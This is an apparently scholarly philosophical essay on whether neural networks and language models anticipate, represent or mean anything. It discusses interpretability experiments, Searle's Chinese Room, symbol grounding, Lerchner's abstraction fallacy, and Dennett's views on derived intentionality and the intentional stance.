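*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports evidence that Claude can choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Claude produces text one fragment at a time, and the Anthropic researchers had expected it to write without a plan and look for a rhyme only at the last word. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before it began the second line, they found activity inside the model that corresponded to "rabbit". When they suppressed that activity, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept of "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

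The whole line changed to suit the new ending, so the early activity was guiding the words in between. But Claude brings about the ending itself, so the state is more like the shopper's list than the detective's. If the line had ended in another word, Claude would have departed from its plan without getting anything wrong about the world. The numbers that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the Sokoban network can be wrong in that way. If someone changed the game so that each push moved a box two squares, the numbers would give the wrong position for the box. Anthropic's researchers warned that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

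### Good predictions without the underlying law

A network can predict very well without having learned what a researcher would expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained one on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. To see whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they trained it a little further on related tasks and looked at how it generalised. One task was to give the gravitational force on a planet, with 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, and its answers were poor. Software that searched for a formula to fit those answers produced a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

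They found something similar in Othello networks whose top predictions were legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. After further training to output the whole board, a network often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as those on the real board. On new tasks, the networks also tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

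This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because they tested how the activations affect the moves that the network was trained to predict, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it learns something new. But it raises a doubt about content, because the state that researchers call "the board" might be better described as "whatever determines which moves are legal", just as the vending machine might detect quarters or quarters-or-slugs.

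Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the force task to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most results were poor, but the researchers tested only five solar systems and did not tell the models that the numbers were forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues set up their network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the network more robust. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, linear probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was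 true. The network that used 100 positions made better predictions.

Liu and colleagues did not intervene on these states, so they have not shown that either version uses what the probes found. They also argue that a model of the world should capture the law behind the data, not just predict the data. Anticipation requires less than this, since a system that had to act on a planet's future position could extend an ellipse, and its prediction could turn out to be wrong. It would not have a separate figure for each influence, as the heating model does. If the sun became heavier, someone could enter the new mass into Newton's equations, but the system with the ellipse would have to wait for new observations.

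### What kind of anticipation this is, and whose

Of these networks, the Sokoban ones come closest to a forward model with search. The chess network looks several moves ahead, though nobody has fully described how, and Claude can choose the end of a line of verse before starting the line. So some networks that nobody programmed to look ahead satisfy the narrower premise of the anticipation argument, which counts software as anticipating when it computes what its actions would lead to and acts on the result.

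None of these experiments tests for the highest grade, at which a system revises its model after a failed prediction. A separate program corrected the networks' errors during training, and the researchers studied how the networks worked afterward. The Sokoban network revises its plans as it plays, which is different from revising its model of how boxes move.

It is harder to say whose meaning these states have. Intervention shows that a state affects what a network does, but the heating device would pass the same test, since changing its 25 to 20 would switch the heater on. A satellite navigator would pass too, because it gives different directions if someone edits its stored map. Yet the map is about roads because people made it to represent them.

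Nobody drew the board that researchers found inside the Othello network, and the researchers did not give it its role in predicting moves, so its meaning can't come from them in the way that the navigator's map gets its meaning from mapmakers. But people did choose the games and set up the training so that a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the next move in the record. People also set up the chess network's training, in which an answer counted as wrong to the extent that it differed from the results of a search through possible moves. Sandmann and colleagues showed that when the chess network passed over a winning sacrifice, it was making a mistake by the standard of its own training. Whether this was also a mistake for the network itself depends on whether training can give a state a function of its own, which no experiment on activations can settle.

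Goldstein and Levinstein treat causal influence as only one of five conditions that philosophers have set for representation. They argue that language models meet all five, including a suitable history of selection, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Searle could accept all these experimental results and still deny that the networks mean anything. The man in the Chinese Room could do the Othello network's arithmetic by hand, and if someone altered the figures on his paper, his answers would change in the same way.

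## Whether following rules for symbols can produce meaning

Searle devised the Chinese Room in response to programs written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which could answer questions about things a story left unsaid. For example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, people say no, and Schank's machines could give the same answer because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle wanted to refute the claim that such a machine literally understands the story.

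John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another a list of questions, and what he hands back the answers. In time, the people outside find his Chinese answers as good as a native speaker's, and as good as his answers to questions about English stories. But he understands only the English stories. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

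Searle also gave the argument step by step, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "Derivation from Axioms". In outline, it runs:

1. Programs consist of formal rules, which identify symbols only by their shape.
2. Minds have content.
3. Following formal rules is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough for a mind.

If the premises are true, a computer might still have a mind, but not because of its program alone. The third premise is the controversial one, and the room is meant to support it. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) draws a weaker lesson from the room: anyone who thinks a system can understand Chinese has to explain how, given that the part that handles the symbols does not.

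### The man and the system

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the larger system made up of him, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system can't understand it either, because the system is just a part of him.

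This last step is a mistake, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a man's teeth are made of enamel but the man is not. Searle considers a version of the reply in which the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He objects that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows about the characters, and the question was whether something other than the man knows more.

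Suppose someone asks the man in Searle's Chinese room, in Chinese, "Do you understand Chinese?" The room's answers match a native speaker's, so the reply will be yes. If someone asks him in English, he will say no. The Chinese answer proves nothing, because a program can print a false sentence. The man's English answer doesn't settle the matter either, because he can report only what he understands, not what the whole system does. So Searle is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think the system understands Chinese, but his response to it doesn't show that the system doesn't.

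He also argues that the reply would count too many things as understanding. A stomach processes information at some level of description, so it too would understand something. To the objection that a stomach takes in food and not information, he answers that the Chinese characters are information only to the people outside. A defender can point to the kind of evidence that researchers got by editing the Othello network's record of the board. A system that understood the hamburger story should likewise have some state that researchers could change from "burned" to "delicious", after which it would answer that the man ate his meal. Nobody has found a state like that in a stomach. This is a difference between the two, but it doesn't establish that the state is about a hamburger.

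### Adding a camera and legs

The robot reply is that a computer limited to exchanging text might understand nothing, but it could understand if it were put in a robot that sees through a camera and moves around. Searle responds that this gives up the claim that thinking is only a matter of formal rules, because it adds causal relations with the world. He also thinks the addition doesn't help. If he sat inside the robot, some of the Chinese characters he received might come from the camera, and some of those he handed out might move the legs. He would know neither and would still be matching shapes.

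The concession does not weaken the narrower anticipation argument, whose defenders can already accept that the heating device's wires help determine what its prediction is about. The rest of Searle's answer again relies on the man's ignorance. A person can see even though no cell in their visual cortex knows that its signals come from an eye. Likewise, we should not expect the man, who is only one component of the robot, to know whether the robot understands anything.

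Another reply proposes a program that simulates the nerve cells of a Chinese speaker, which makes it relevant to neural networks. In response, Searle imagines a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to one between nerve cells. The system produces answers in Chinese, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand the language. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce intentional states. Someone who thinks the pattern is what gives the brain that power will not be convinced by this example.

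### A dictionary with no way out

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. The learner looks up the word for "horse" and finds a definition containing the Chinese words for "large", "animal" and "hoof". Looking those up leads only to more definitions in Chinese. The learner could memorise every connection in the dictionary and still not know that any of the words has to do with horses.

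Harnad asks how symbols can have a meaning that belongs to the system and is not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His example of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary explains the difficulty more clearly than Searle's Chinese room does, because it shows that the missing part is a connection between at least some of the words and the things they stand for.

The learner would not need such a connection for every word. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress ends if the learner already knows enough of the words used in the definitions. Someone who could recognise animals, hooves and large things could work out "horse" from its definition. The paper considers how small this starting vocabulary could be. It assumes that these words get their meaning from something other than definitions, almost certainly from the ability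 to pick out what they refer to by perceiving and acting.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad, unlike Searle, criticized only systems of explicit symbols and rules. He was hopeful about a hybrid in which a neural network connects the symbols to the world. For example, the network might learn to tell horses from cows in camera images and pass the result to the part of the system that handles the word "horse".

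*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) adds that if a system starts with only formal rules, no process by which it acquires meaning can rely on its beliefs, desires or attention, because it doesn't have any yet. A child can learn "horse" when a parent points, but only by attending to what the parent is pointing at. Training a network on labelled pictures seems to meet this condition, since a separate program adjusts the network's weights and the network doesn't have to intend anything.

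### Rapaport's case for symbols

The computer scientist William Rapaport rejects Searle's third premise. His article "Semantics as Syntax", in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), argues that formal relations among symbols can supply meaning if the system has the right symbols. He defines syntax broadly, as the properties of the members of a single set and the relations among them. Semantics concerns the relations between two sets, such as words and the things they stand for. But if we combine the two sets into one, the relations between words and things become relations among the members of a single set, so they count as syntax.

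This might look like a trick with definitions, because the Chinese Room still has no hamburger in it when words and hamburgers are put in the same set. Rapaport answers that real hamburgers don't get into people's heads either. When someone sees a hamburger, some of their nerve cells become active and represent it. Other cells represent the word "hamburger", so connecting the word to what it stands for means connecting two groups of cells in the same brain. A computer with a camera could likewise have one internal symbol for the word and another for the hamburger it sees. Searle objects that the second is just another symbol. Rapaport agrees, but says semantics works this way in people too.

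He combines the two replies that Searle had treated separately. The robot's camera supplies the internal symbols for things, and the whole system understands, not the man. This is a better reply than either on its own. If receiving only internal signals prevented a robot from understanding the world, it would prevent people too, so Searle has to find some other difference between robots and people.

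To explain how the system understands its symbols for things, Rapaport says that we understand one set of symbols by relating it to another that we already understand. The last set in such a chain has no other set to relate to, and he says we understand it by getting used to it. His example is a made-up notation with a rule that lets someone who has F3(A, B) and A write B. A reader could learn to use the notation without any explanation. The notation is ordinary logic, and F3(A, B) means "if A, then B".

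But a person could get used to a pattern without finding out what it is about. Rapaport himself notes that the same symbols can have entirely distinct interpretations, and gives the example of a set of mathematical symbols that fits both the whole numbers under addition and pairs of whole numbers. Getting used to the symbols would not reveal which of these they were about, just as the sum 18 − 1 + 8 could be about a room or a bank account. The internal hamburger symbol seems to be about hamburgers because hamburgers in front of the camera cause it. This causal link extends outside the system, so internal relations alone don't supply it.

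Rapaport's account explains how a word could be connected to what a system perceives. If a robot has a camera, such connections may give its symbols content, but that content would depend partly on the camera and not only on the rules for symbols. So Rapaport has not refuted the third premise as Searle meant it.

### Whether anything computes without an interpreter

Searle's remark about the stomach suggests another argument, which doesn't depend on intuitions about understanding. Perhaps a physical object runs a program only because somebody interprets it that way. If so, computation can't be the source of meaning, because it requires an interpreter whose thoughts already have meaning.

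Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, illustrate this with a logic gate, a basic electronic component of computers. The gate takes two voltages as input and gives one as output:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading with 5 V as "true" | Reading with 0 V as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
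| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If 5 volts stands for "true", the gate computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts stands for "true", it computes "or", because its output is true when at least one input is. The gate is physically the same in both cases. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that a more complex system has fewer consistent interpretations, but maintain that the function it computes still depends on someone's choice of what the voltages stand for.

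The philosopher Hilary Putnam went further in 1988, arguing that with a suitable mapping we can interpret any physical system, such as a rock, as carrying out any computation over a limited period. Searle similarly held that everything is a digital computer at some level of description. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* questions this, and points out that it would make the computational theory of mind empty, since a train or a tree would be a computer too. Bishop uses Putnam's result to argue that if running the right program were enough for consciousness, rocks would be conscious.

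Putnam's mapping is much weaker than what an engineer means by running a program. To interpret a rock as adding 18 and 3, someone has to work out the steps, then assign each one to a state that the rock passes through. The assignment doesn't specify what the rock would have done with 18 and 8. The heating device gives a different result if someone changes the figure for the heater, whether or not anyone is interpreting the device.

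### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, develops the argument in more detail. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, though PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he does not present the findings as his employer's view. He starts from the usual account of what it takes for a device to run a program. The device is in a physical state p, and the laws of physics take it to another state p′. In the program, a step A leads to a step A′. The device runs the program if there is a mapping f such that:

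f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

In the heating device, p could be the voltages that stand for 18 − 1 + 3, and p′ the voltages that stand for 20. Lerchner argues that neither A nor f is in the device. He holds that A is a concept, and that concepts exist only in a being that has formed them from its own experience. The mapping f is an association that this being makes between voltages and concepts. In his view, computation therefore needs a "mapmaker" that is already conscious, so it can't produce consciousness. He calls the opposite view the "abstraction fallacy" because it confuses a description of a process with the process itself, and he compares it to expecting a computer simulation of photosynthesis to produce glucose.

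Lerchner also rejects the robot reply. A sensor turns heat into a voltage, and a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltage into a number. The robot's program then works only on numbers, and motors turn its results back into movement. In his view, sensors just give the program more symbols. He uses the term "transduction fallacy" for the assumption that manipulating these symbols could produce a subject that experiences anything.

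But he agrees that sensors solve the "referential" part of Harnad's problem, because they connect symbols to the outside world, so the symbols are no longer defined only by other symbols. This is a large concession about meaning, since it allows that a robot's symbols can refer to things, even though he denies that the robot experiences those things. His argument counts against original meaning in robots only if genuine concepts require experience. He asserts that they do, and Searle's later connection principle would support something like this premise, but Dretske and Tye would reject it.

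Lerchner also argues, correctly, that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because of what the voltage stands for. But a nerve cell also fires because of its electrical and chemical state, so if this ruled out meaning in computers, it would seem to rule it out in brains. He answers that an organism's concepts are physically part of it, whereas people assign a computer's symbols from outside. That may be true of a programmer's labels, but nobody assigned the Othello network's record of the board.

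Bishop and Nasuto agree with Lerchner but argue that his main ideas are not new. They trace these ideas to the writer Alfred Korzybski's 1933 statement that the map is not the territory, and to Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. They also cite Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who in 1986 described programs whose memory contents formed unexpected patterns when displayed on a screen. One program seemed to be drawing circles, although the idea of a circle had played no part in its design.

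### The mechanist reply

Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski defend a mechanist account, on which physical systems can compute whether or not anyone interprets them. As Lerchner describes Piccinini's version, a computer manipulates "digits", physical states that the system's own organisation distinguishes. What the digits represent does not matter. For example, a logic gate might output 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts, and the next component responds to that output, whatever anyone takes 5 volts to mean. According to Bishop and Nasuto, Miłkowski holds that natural selection can give a mechanism its computational function without any designer or interpreter.

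Lerchner replies that physics can make a voltage stable but can't make it a symbol, because someone has to decide which voltages count as the same. He imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages, which we could interpret as a melody, as the same melody backwards, or as stock prices. Bishop and Nasuto similarly reply to Miłkowski that selection may explain why a mechanism exists and what it contributes to survival, but someone still has to choose what counts as an input, an output and a state. In their view, computation is a way of describing nature, not something that happens in it.

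The mechanists have the stronger argument about computation. Each component in a circuit has a threshold, so it treats some incoming voltages alike and others differently. Swapping the labels "and" and "or" doesn't change that pattern, just as switching from miles to kilometers doesn't change a road's length. But this doesn't explain meaning. Piccinini's definition of computation doesn't rely on representation, so a system could satisfy it without being about anything. The same digits could represent the melody or the stock prices. Bishop and Nasuto are therefore right that a physical basis for computation does not by itself make a system's states significant to the system.

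The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai makes a similar distinction in a reply that Bishop and Nasuto discuss. People may assign the label "1" to a voltage, but voltages affect one another without any labels. Kanai writes, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." He proposes that consciousness depends on this intrinsic causal organisation. Bishop and Nasuto object that "the right organisation" is an abstract category, so someone still has to decide which systems belong to it. This objection would apply equally to their own view that consciousness depends on a self-maintaining metabolism, because "metabolism" is also an abstract category. Cells had metabolisms before anybody defined the word, and a system could likewise have the right organisation before anybody classified it.

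In a 2026 draft cited by Bishop and Nasuto, the independent scholar Seraphina Astra accuses Lerchner of circular reasoning. The charge seems fair at least where he defines a concept as something that only an experiencing being can have, since anyone who thinks a machine could have concepts would reject that definition. *Computation enables action*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, credits him with clarifying some concepts but calls it absurd to suppose that machine consciousness is impossible, because there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner could agree that brains aren't magical. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of what it is physically made of and how it works, but not because of its program.

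### Machines that might have a mind

Searle also left open the possibility that a computer could think. In 1980, he denied only that something could think solely because it was running the right program. He said that a machine could obviously think, since we are such machines, and that an artificial machine could too if its nervous system were enough like ours. He even said that a digital computer could think, in the sense that people run any number of programs and can think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his argument a broader aim, describing it as intended to show that digital computers can never understand language or think.

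Bishop and Nasuto report an analogy that Ron Chrisley uses to make a related point about consciousness. Driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, since the driver also needs skill and a good pit crew, but a McLaren can still win and the car can make a difference. Similarly, computation might be an essential part of a larger set of conditions that together produce consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes alone would produce consciousness and that calling them computation would add nothing. But if the mechanists are right, the computation is one of those physical processes and not just a name for them.

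Searle's argument can't show that a particular computer lacks understanding unless we know which causal powers a brain needs for understanding and whether the computer has them. Searle compared this to asking whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could photosynthesize. We can answer that by testing for sugar, but he offered no comparable test for intentionality.

Living nerve cells may not be enough either. Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot connected to a network of rat nerve cells growing on a grid of electrodes. The cells received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands back. Bishop and Nasuto report that the system showed no evidence of understanding or independent agency, although without an agreed test it is hard to know what would count as evidence. They point out that they accept a version of the systems reply, as functionalists and mechanists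 do, because all three groups attribute understanding to a whole system and not to one of its parts. But Bishop and Nasuto think the system must be a living organism that maintains itself, and they regard a robot that merely behaves like a mouse as a "zombie mouse" with nothing at stake.

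## Borrowed meaning and meaning of one's own

Someone can deny that machines have meaning of their own without taking any view of the Chinese Room. The clearest example is the computerised encyclopedia, which answers questions but borrows all its meaning from the people who wrote its entries and read its answers. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, compares it with a chess computer, whose goals are less slavish because it works to defeat its user and conceal its plans. Some of the chess computer's states represent the position on the board, and others represent ways the game might continue. Most people would still call it a toy whose states mean something only because of the people who build it and play against it. On this view, the same is true of any artefact, however sophisticated. Dennett argues that anyone who accepts this has to say the same about people.

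### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett begins with the vending machine that accepts metal slugs as American quarters. Suppose its owner ships it to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as American quarters, so an ordinary vending machine can't distinguish them. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the coin detector into exactly the state that a quarter used to produce. Accepting the quarter-balboa would have been a mistake in the United States, but in Panama it is correct and accepting an American quarter is the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

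It is hard to say when the state's meaning changes. Dennett imagines that the detector has a counter, which nobody resets when the machine moves to Panama after ten years in the United States. He asks whether its response to the first coin there is a correct detection of a quarter-balboa or a false detection of a quarter. His answer follows Ruth Millikan, who holds that a thing's proper function depends on its history of selection. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first detection is correct. If the machine arrived by accident, its state means nothing until somebody notices that it can detect quarter-balboas and uses it for that.

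Many philosophers would accept this about a vending machine, because they regard talk of its mistakes as a figure of speech, but they disagree with Dennett when he applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose a man called Jones unknowingly travels to a planet of schmorses, animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When he sees one, he could be described as wrongly believing that it is a horse or as rightly believing that it is a schmorse. Searle, Jerry Fodor and others hold that there is a fact about which belief Jones has, even if nobody can find it out. Dennett thinks Jones is in the same position as the coin detector. His history, surroundings and behaviour may favour one interpretation, but if they leave two open, nothing else determines which belief he has.

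The Panama example shows that the meaning of a state can depend on something outside the system, but that alone doesn't make the meaning borrowed. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that the content of people's thoughts also depends on their surroundings, but he still thinks each thought has a definite content. The meaning of the vending machine's state is borrowed because it depends on somebody else's purpose. A harder case would be a machine that starts with somebody else's purpose and develops purposes of its own.

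### The robot and the sleeper

Suppose someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four centuries, and the sleeper can't count on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation with plenty of water and sunlight might work, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a road there. So the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule. Dennett compares the fixed installation to a plant and the robot to an animal.

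Since the sleeper will be unconscious, the robot has to run without instructions. It needs sensors and programs for finding energy, recognising danger and revising its plans. It may have to compete for energy and lubricants with robots built by other people who had the same idea, and to calculate when an alliance would help. It also has to monitor its own internal states, and it could report what it takes them to mean. It derives lesser goals from its overall goal of protecting the sleeper, and some of them may occupy it for a century. Not all of these lesser goals will serve the sleeper. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission for some other cause.

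Unlike the encyclopedia, this robot will stop running if it finds no energy. But at first only the sleeper's survival counts. The robot has to keep itself running only because the capsule is inside it, and a move is bad if it makes the robot less able to protect the capsule. If the robot fell to pieces in 2401 just after the sleeper climbed out unharmed, it would have fulfilled its purpose. Its destruction could be a loss by some other standard only if it had acquired goals that don't serve the sleeper, as Dennett supposes it might.

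The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things in 1976 as "survival machines" for their genes. Dennett uses the comparison to turn the claim about artefacts against the people who make it:

1. Anything that exists to serve another's survival has only derived meaning, however sophisticated it is.
2. The robot exists to serve the sleeper's survival, so it has only derived meaning.
3. Natural selection shaped people as vehicles for the survival of their genes.
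4. So people have only derived meaning too.

People can ignore the interests of their genes, for example by choosing not to have children, but the robot can neglect the sleeper too. Someone who is certain that people have original meaning can instead reject the first premise, but then the robot's origin doesn't prevent it from having original meaning either. Dennett prefers to give up original meaning, at least in the traditional sense. Either way, it is hard to maintain that people have original meaning and that no artefact could, unless an engineer and natural selection differ in a relevant way.

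### Whether natural selection can lend meaning

Unlike people, genes intend nothing. An encyclopedia borrows its meaning from people, who have meaning of their own, but a gene is only a stretch of DNA. Dennett raises this objection himself and answers that the source of meaning is the process of natural selection, while genes merely benefit from that process. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but it favours features for particular reasons. Hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because of the sound they make, so a heart is for circulating blood, and one that doesn't do so has failed. He concludes that if anything has original meaning, which isn't borrowed from something else, it is natural selection.

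Natural selection explains how a standard of success can exist without a designer, but calling human meaning "derived" on that basis stretches the word, since natural selection doesn't interpret anybody. Someone who thinks human meaning is original can accept the whole evolutionary story as an explanation of how it arose. The robot would still differ from people, because its first purpose, unlike theirs, came from a mind.

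Jochen Szangolies looks inside the system for meaning that isn't borrowed. The blog Conscious Entities describes his proposal, which draws on John von Neumann's work on patterns that copy themselves in a grid of cells. Szangolies holds that a symbol's meaning lies in the action it causes, so a pattern that causes itself to build a copy means something to itself and needs no outside reader. If sensory input changes what the pattern builds, the pattern can also be about something in the world. Szangolies agrees with the blog that the proposal doesn't settle which of several things the pattern is about.

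Another reply is that an outside origin doesn't make meaning borrowed. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, gives the example of a shirt that is white partly because its owner avoided dripping coffee on it that morning. Nobody would call the shirt's colour derived. Calling a computer's meaning derived makes the stronger claim that the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer's states are for.

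Nanay likewise denies that natural selection is enough. If we say that someone's heart is for pumping blood because selection favoured ancestral hearts that pumped it, we assume that all these hearts are the same kind of organ. Defining that kind by its function would be circular. We can't define it by shape, since a malformed heart is still a heart, or by descent, since an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but is a different kind of organ.

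If this argument about kinds works, it also undermines the ordinary claim that selection gave hearts the function of pumping, and that claim seems more secure than any step in the argument. The shirt example is more persuasive, but it supports the case for the robot having meaning of its own as much as the case for people. If an outside cause doesn't make meaning borrowed, neither does the fact that somebody built the robot. For the robot's meaning to be borrowed, its design would also have to explain what all its states are for, including those that guide a century-long project nobody foresaw. Nanay finds it more promising to defend machines by pointing to systems that acquire abilities their designers did not build in. Fred Dretske took a similar view of the robot, telling Dennett that a machine could acquire original meaning by learning, though it couldn't have any at the moment of its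 creation.

### Whether there is a fact about what someone means

Much of the disagreement is about how definite meaning is, more than about where it comes from. Dennett imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, which so far has always been methane. When visitors show the tribe some acetylene, its members call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas made of hydrogen and carbon. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours either meaning. Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which they meant, while his opponents think there is one, even if nobody can discover it.

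The example shows that a word can be indefinite in a case its users have never met, but not that it is indefinite everywhere, since the tribe would certainly be wrong to call water "glug". McCarthy (1986) objected, in a letter to Dennett, that things with two equally good interpretations are rare and depend on some symmetry in the example. He compared interpretation to codebreaking. A long message in a simple cipher almost never has two sensible solutions, because a guess about one letter has to work wherever that letter occurs. He expected a reasonably elaborate robot to have only one interpretation too. This is a good reply to the charge that a machine's states could mean anything, but it doesn't make their meaning the machine's own, since even a coded message with only one solution gets its meaning from the person who wrote it.

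People also seem to know directly what they mean. Saul Kripke, presenting a position he has some sympathy for, asks whether he doesn't know directly that he means "plus" by "plus". Dennett replies that evolution doesn't guarantee anyone such knowledge, and that an animal's behaviour can have a meaning the animal doesn't know about. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for its foster parents' attention. It surely doesn't know why it does this, but Dennett holds that the behaviour still has a meaning for the cuckoo. If he is right, something can have a meaning for a system that has no access to that meaning. But the cuckoo gets more food by removing the eggs, whereas the coin detector gains nothing by detecting a coin correctly.

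### The intentional stance

If there is no deeper fact about what a system means, then for Dennett the success of a method of prediction makes it right to say that the system believes one thing and not another. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduces the method with a chess computer. Its opponent could try to predict the next move from the physics of the circuits (the physical stance) or from the program's instructions (the design stance), but both are hopeless in practice against a good program. The opponent does better to adopt the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational player with information and goals, and working out its best move.

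Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, generalises this. To predict what a thing will do, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act on those beliefs and desires. The method works for people and most animals. Dennett also applies it to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even to lightning, which an electrician described to him as always wanting the best way to the ground.

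McCarthy's thermostat, with its three beliefs about the room, is a test of how far this can go. McCarthy gave it no other beliefs, not even one about whether the heat is on. Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, called the claim that thermostats have beliefs his favourite exaggeration about computers. McCarthy had already replied to him in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he credited beliefs only to systems best described that way, not to every light switch. For example, a child who is told that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot understands what will happen.

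McCarthy once found his house too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, because the fault was a stuck valve. Thinking in terms of beliefs helped him list possible faults, but "the upstairs thermometer reads too low" would have worked as well. He admitted that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat has only a modest benefit. The benefit is greater for thermostats as a class, which can share the three beliefs even if they measure temperature in different ways.

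*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a test for when beliefs explain something that a mechanism does not. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli, and no single mechanism explains them all. Saying that it wants food, and does what it thinks will provide some, unites behaviour that would otherwise seem unconnected. An ordinary thermostat has one job and one mechanism for doing it, so attributing beliefs to it explains nothing more. Different thermostats have no common mechanism, but the design stance already captures their common function.

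In 1971, Dennett wrote that, in defining intentional systems, he was claiming only that ascribing beliefs and desires to them helps to explain and predict their behaviour, not that they really have beliefs and desires. Ten years later he went further, holding that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On this later view, belief is objective, but only someone who adopts the stance can detect it.

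Even so, we learn little about what is inside a system by predicting its behavior successfully. In the original heater example, an observer could predict what both devices would do by supposing that they want the room warm and believe that heating will warm it, though only one contained a forward model. Observers can use the stance to identify a pattern in what a system does, but researchers need other methods, such as the interventions on the Othello network, to find out what produces the pattern. An observer using the stance would also make the same predictions whether the system's meaning was original or derived. Dennett would say that this leaves no further question to answer, while Searle would say that the stance fails to address whether the meaning is original or derived.

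### Beliefs without needs

The intentional stance involves stakes because it attributes desires. Dennett imagined visitors to another planet interpreting its creatures, and wrote that the visitors could start from what the creatures need to survive and reproduce. His later list of basic human desires begins with survival, the absence of pain, and food. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies the intentional stance to chatbots, which have no such needs.

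Frankish adopts a "shallow" theory of belief to give the models the benefit of the doubt. On this theory, to believe something is to be disposed to respond appropriately in a wide range of situations, whatever is going on inside. A "deep" theory instead defines belief as having an internal state that represents what is believed.

Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. In reply to further questions, it said that Balzac was not in Rome that day and that the bride was in Berdychiv too. It also answered Berdychiv when he asked where Sally should go to see where her favourite author married, given that her favourite author is Balzac. Nobody could work out these answers from the network's billions of numbers. Knowing that its developers designed it to reply suitably doesn't help much, because that doesn't reveal which reply it will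 give. But anyone could predict the answers by supposing that the model believes Balzac married in Berdychiv. On another trial it said Paris, and Frankish admits that some responses can't be interpreted this way. Still, he concludes that by this standard language models have a great many beliefs.

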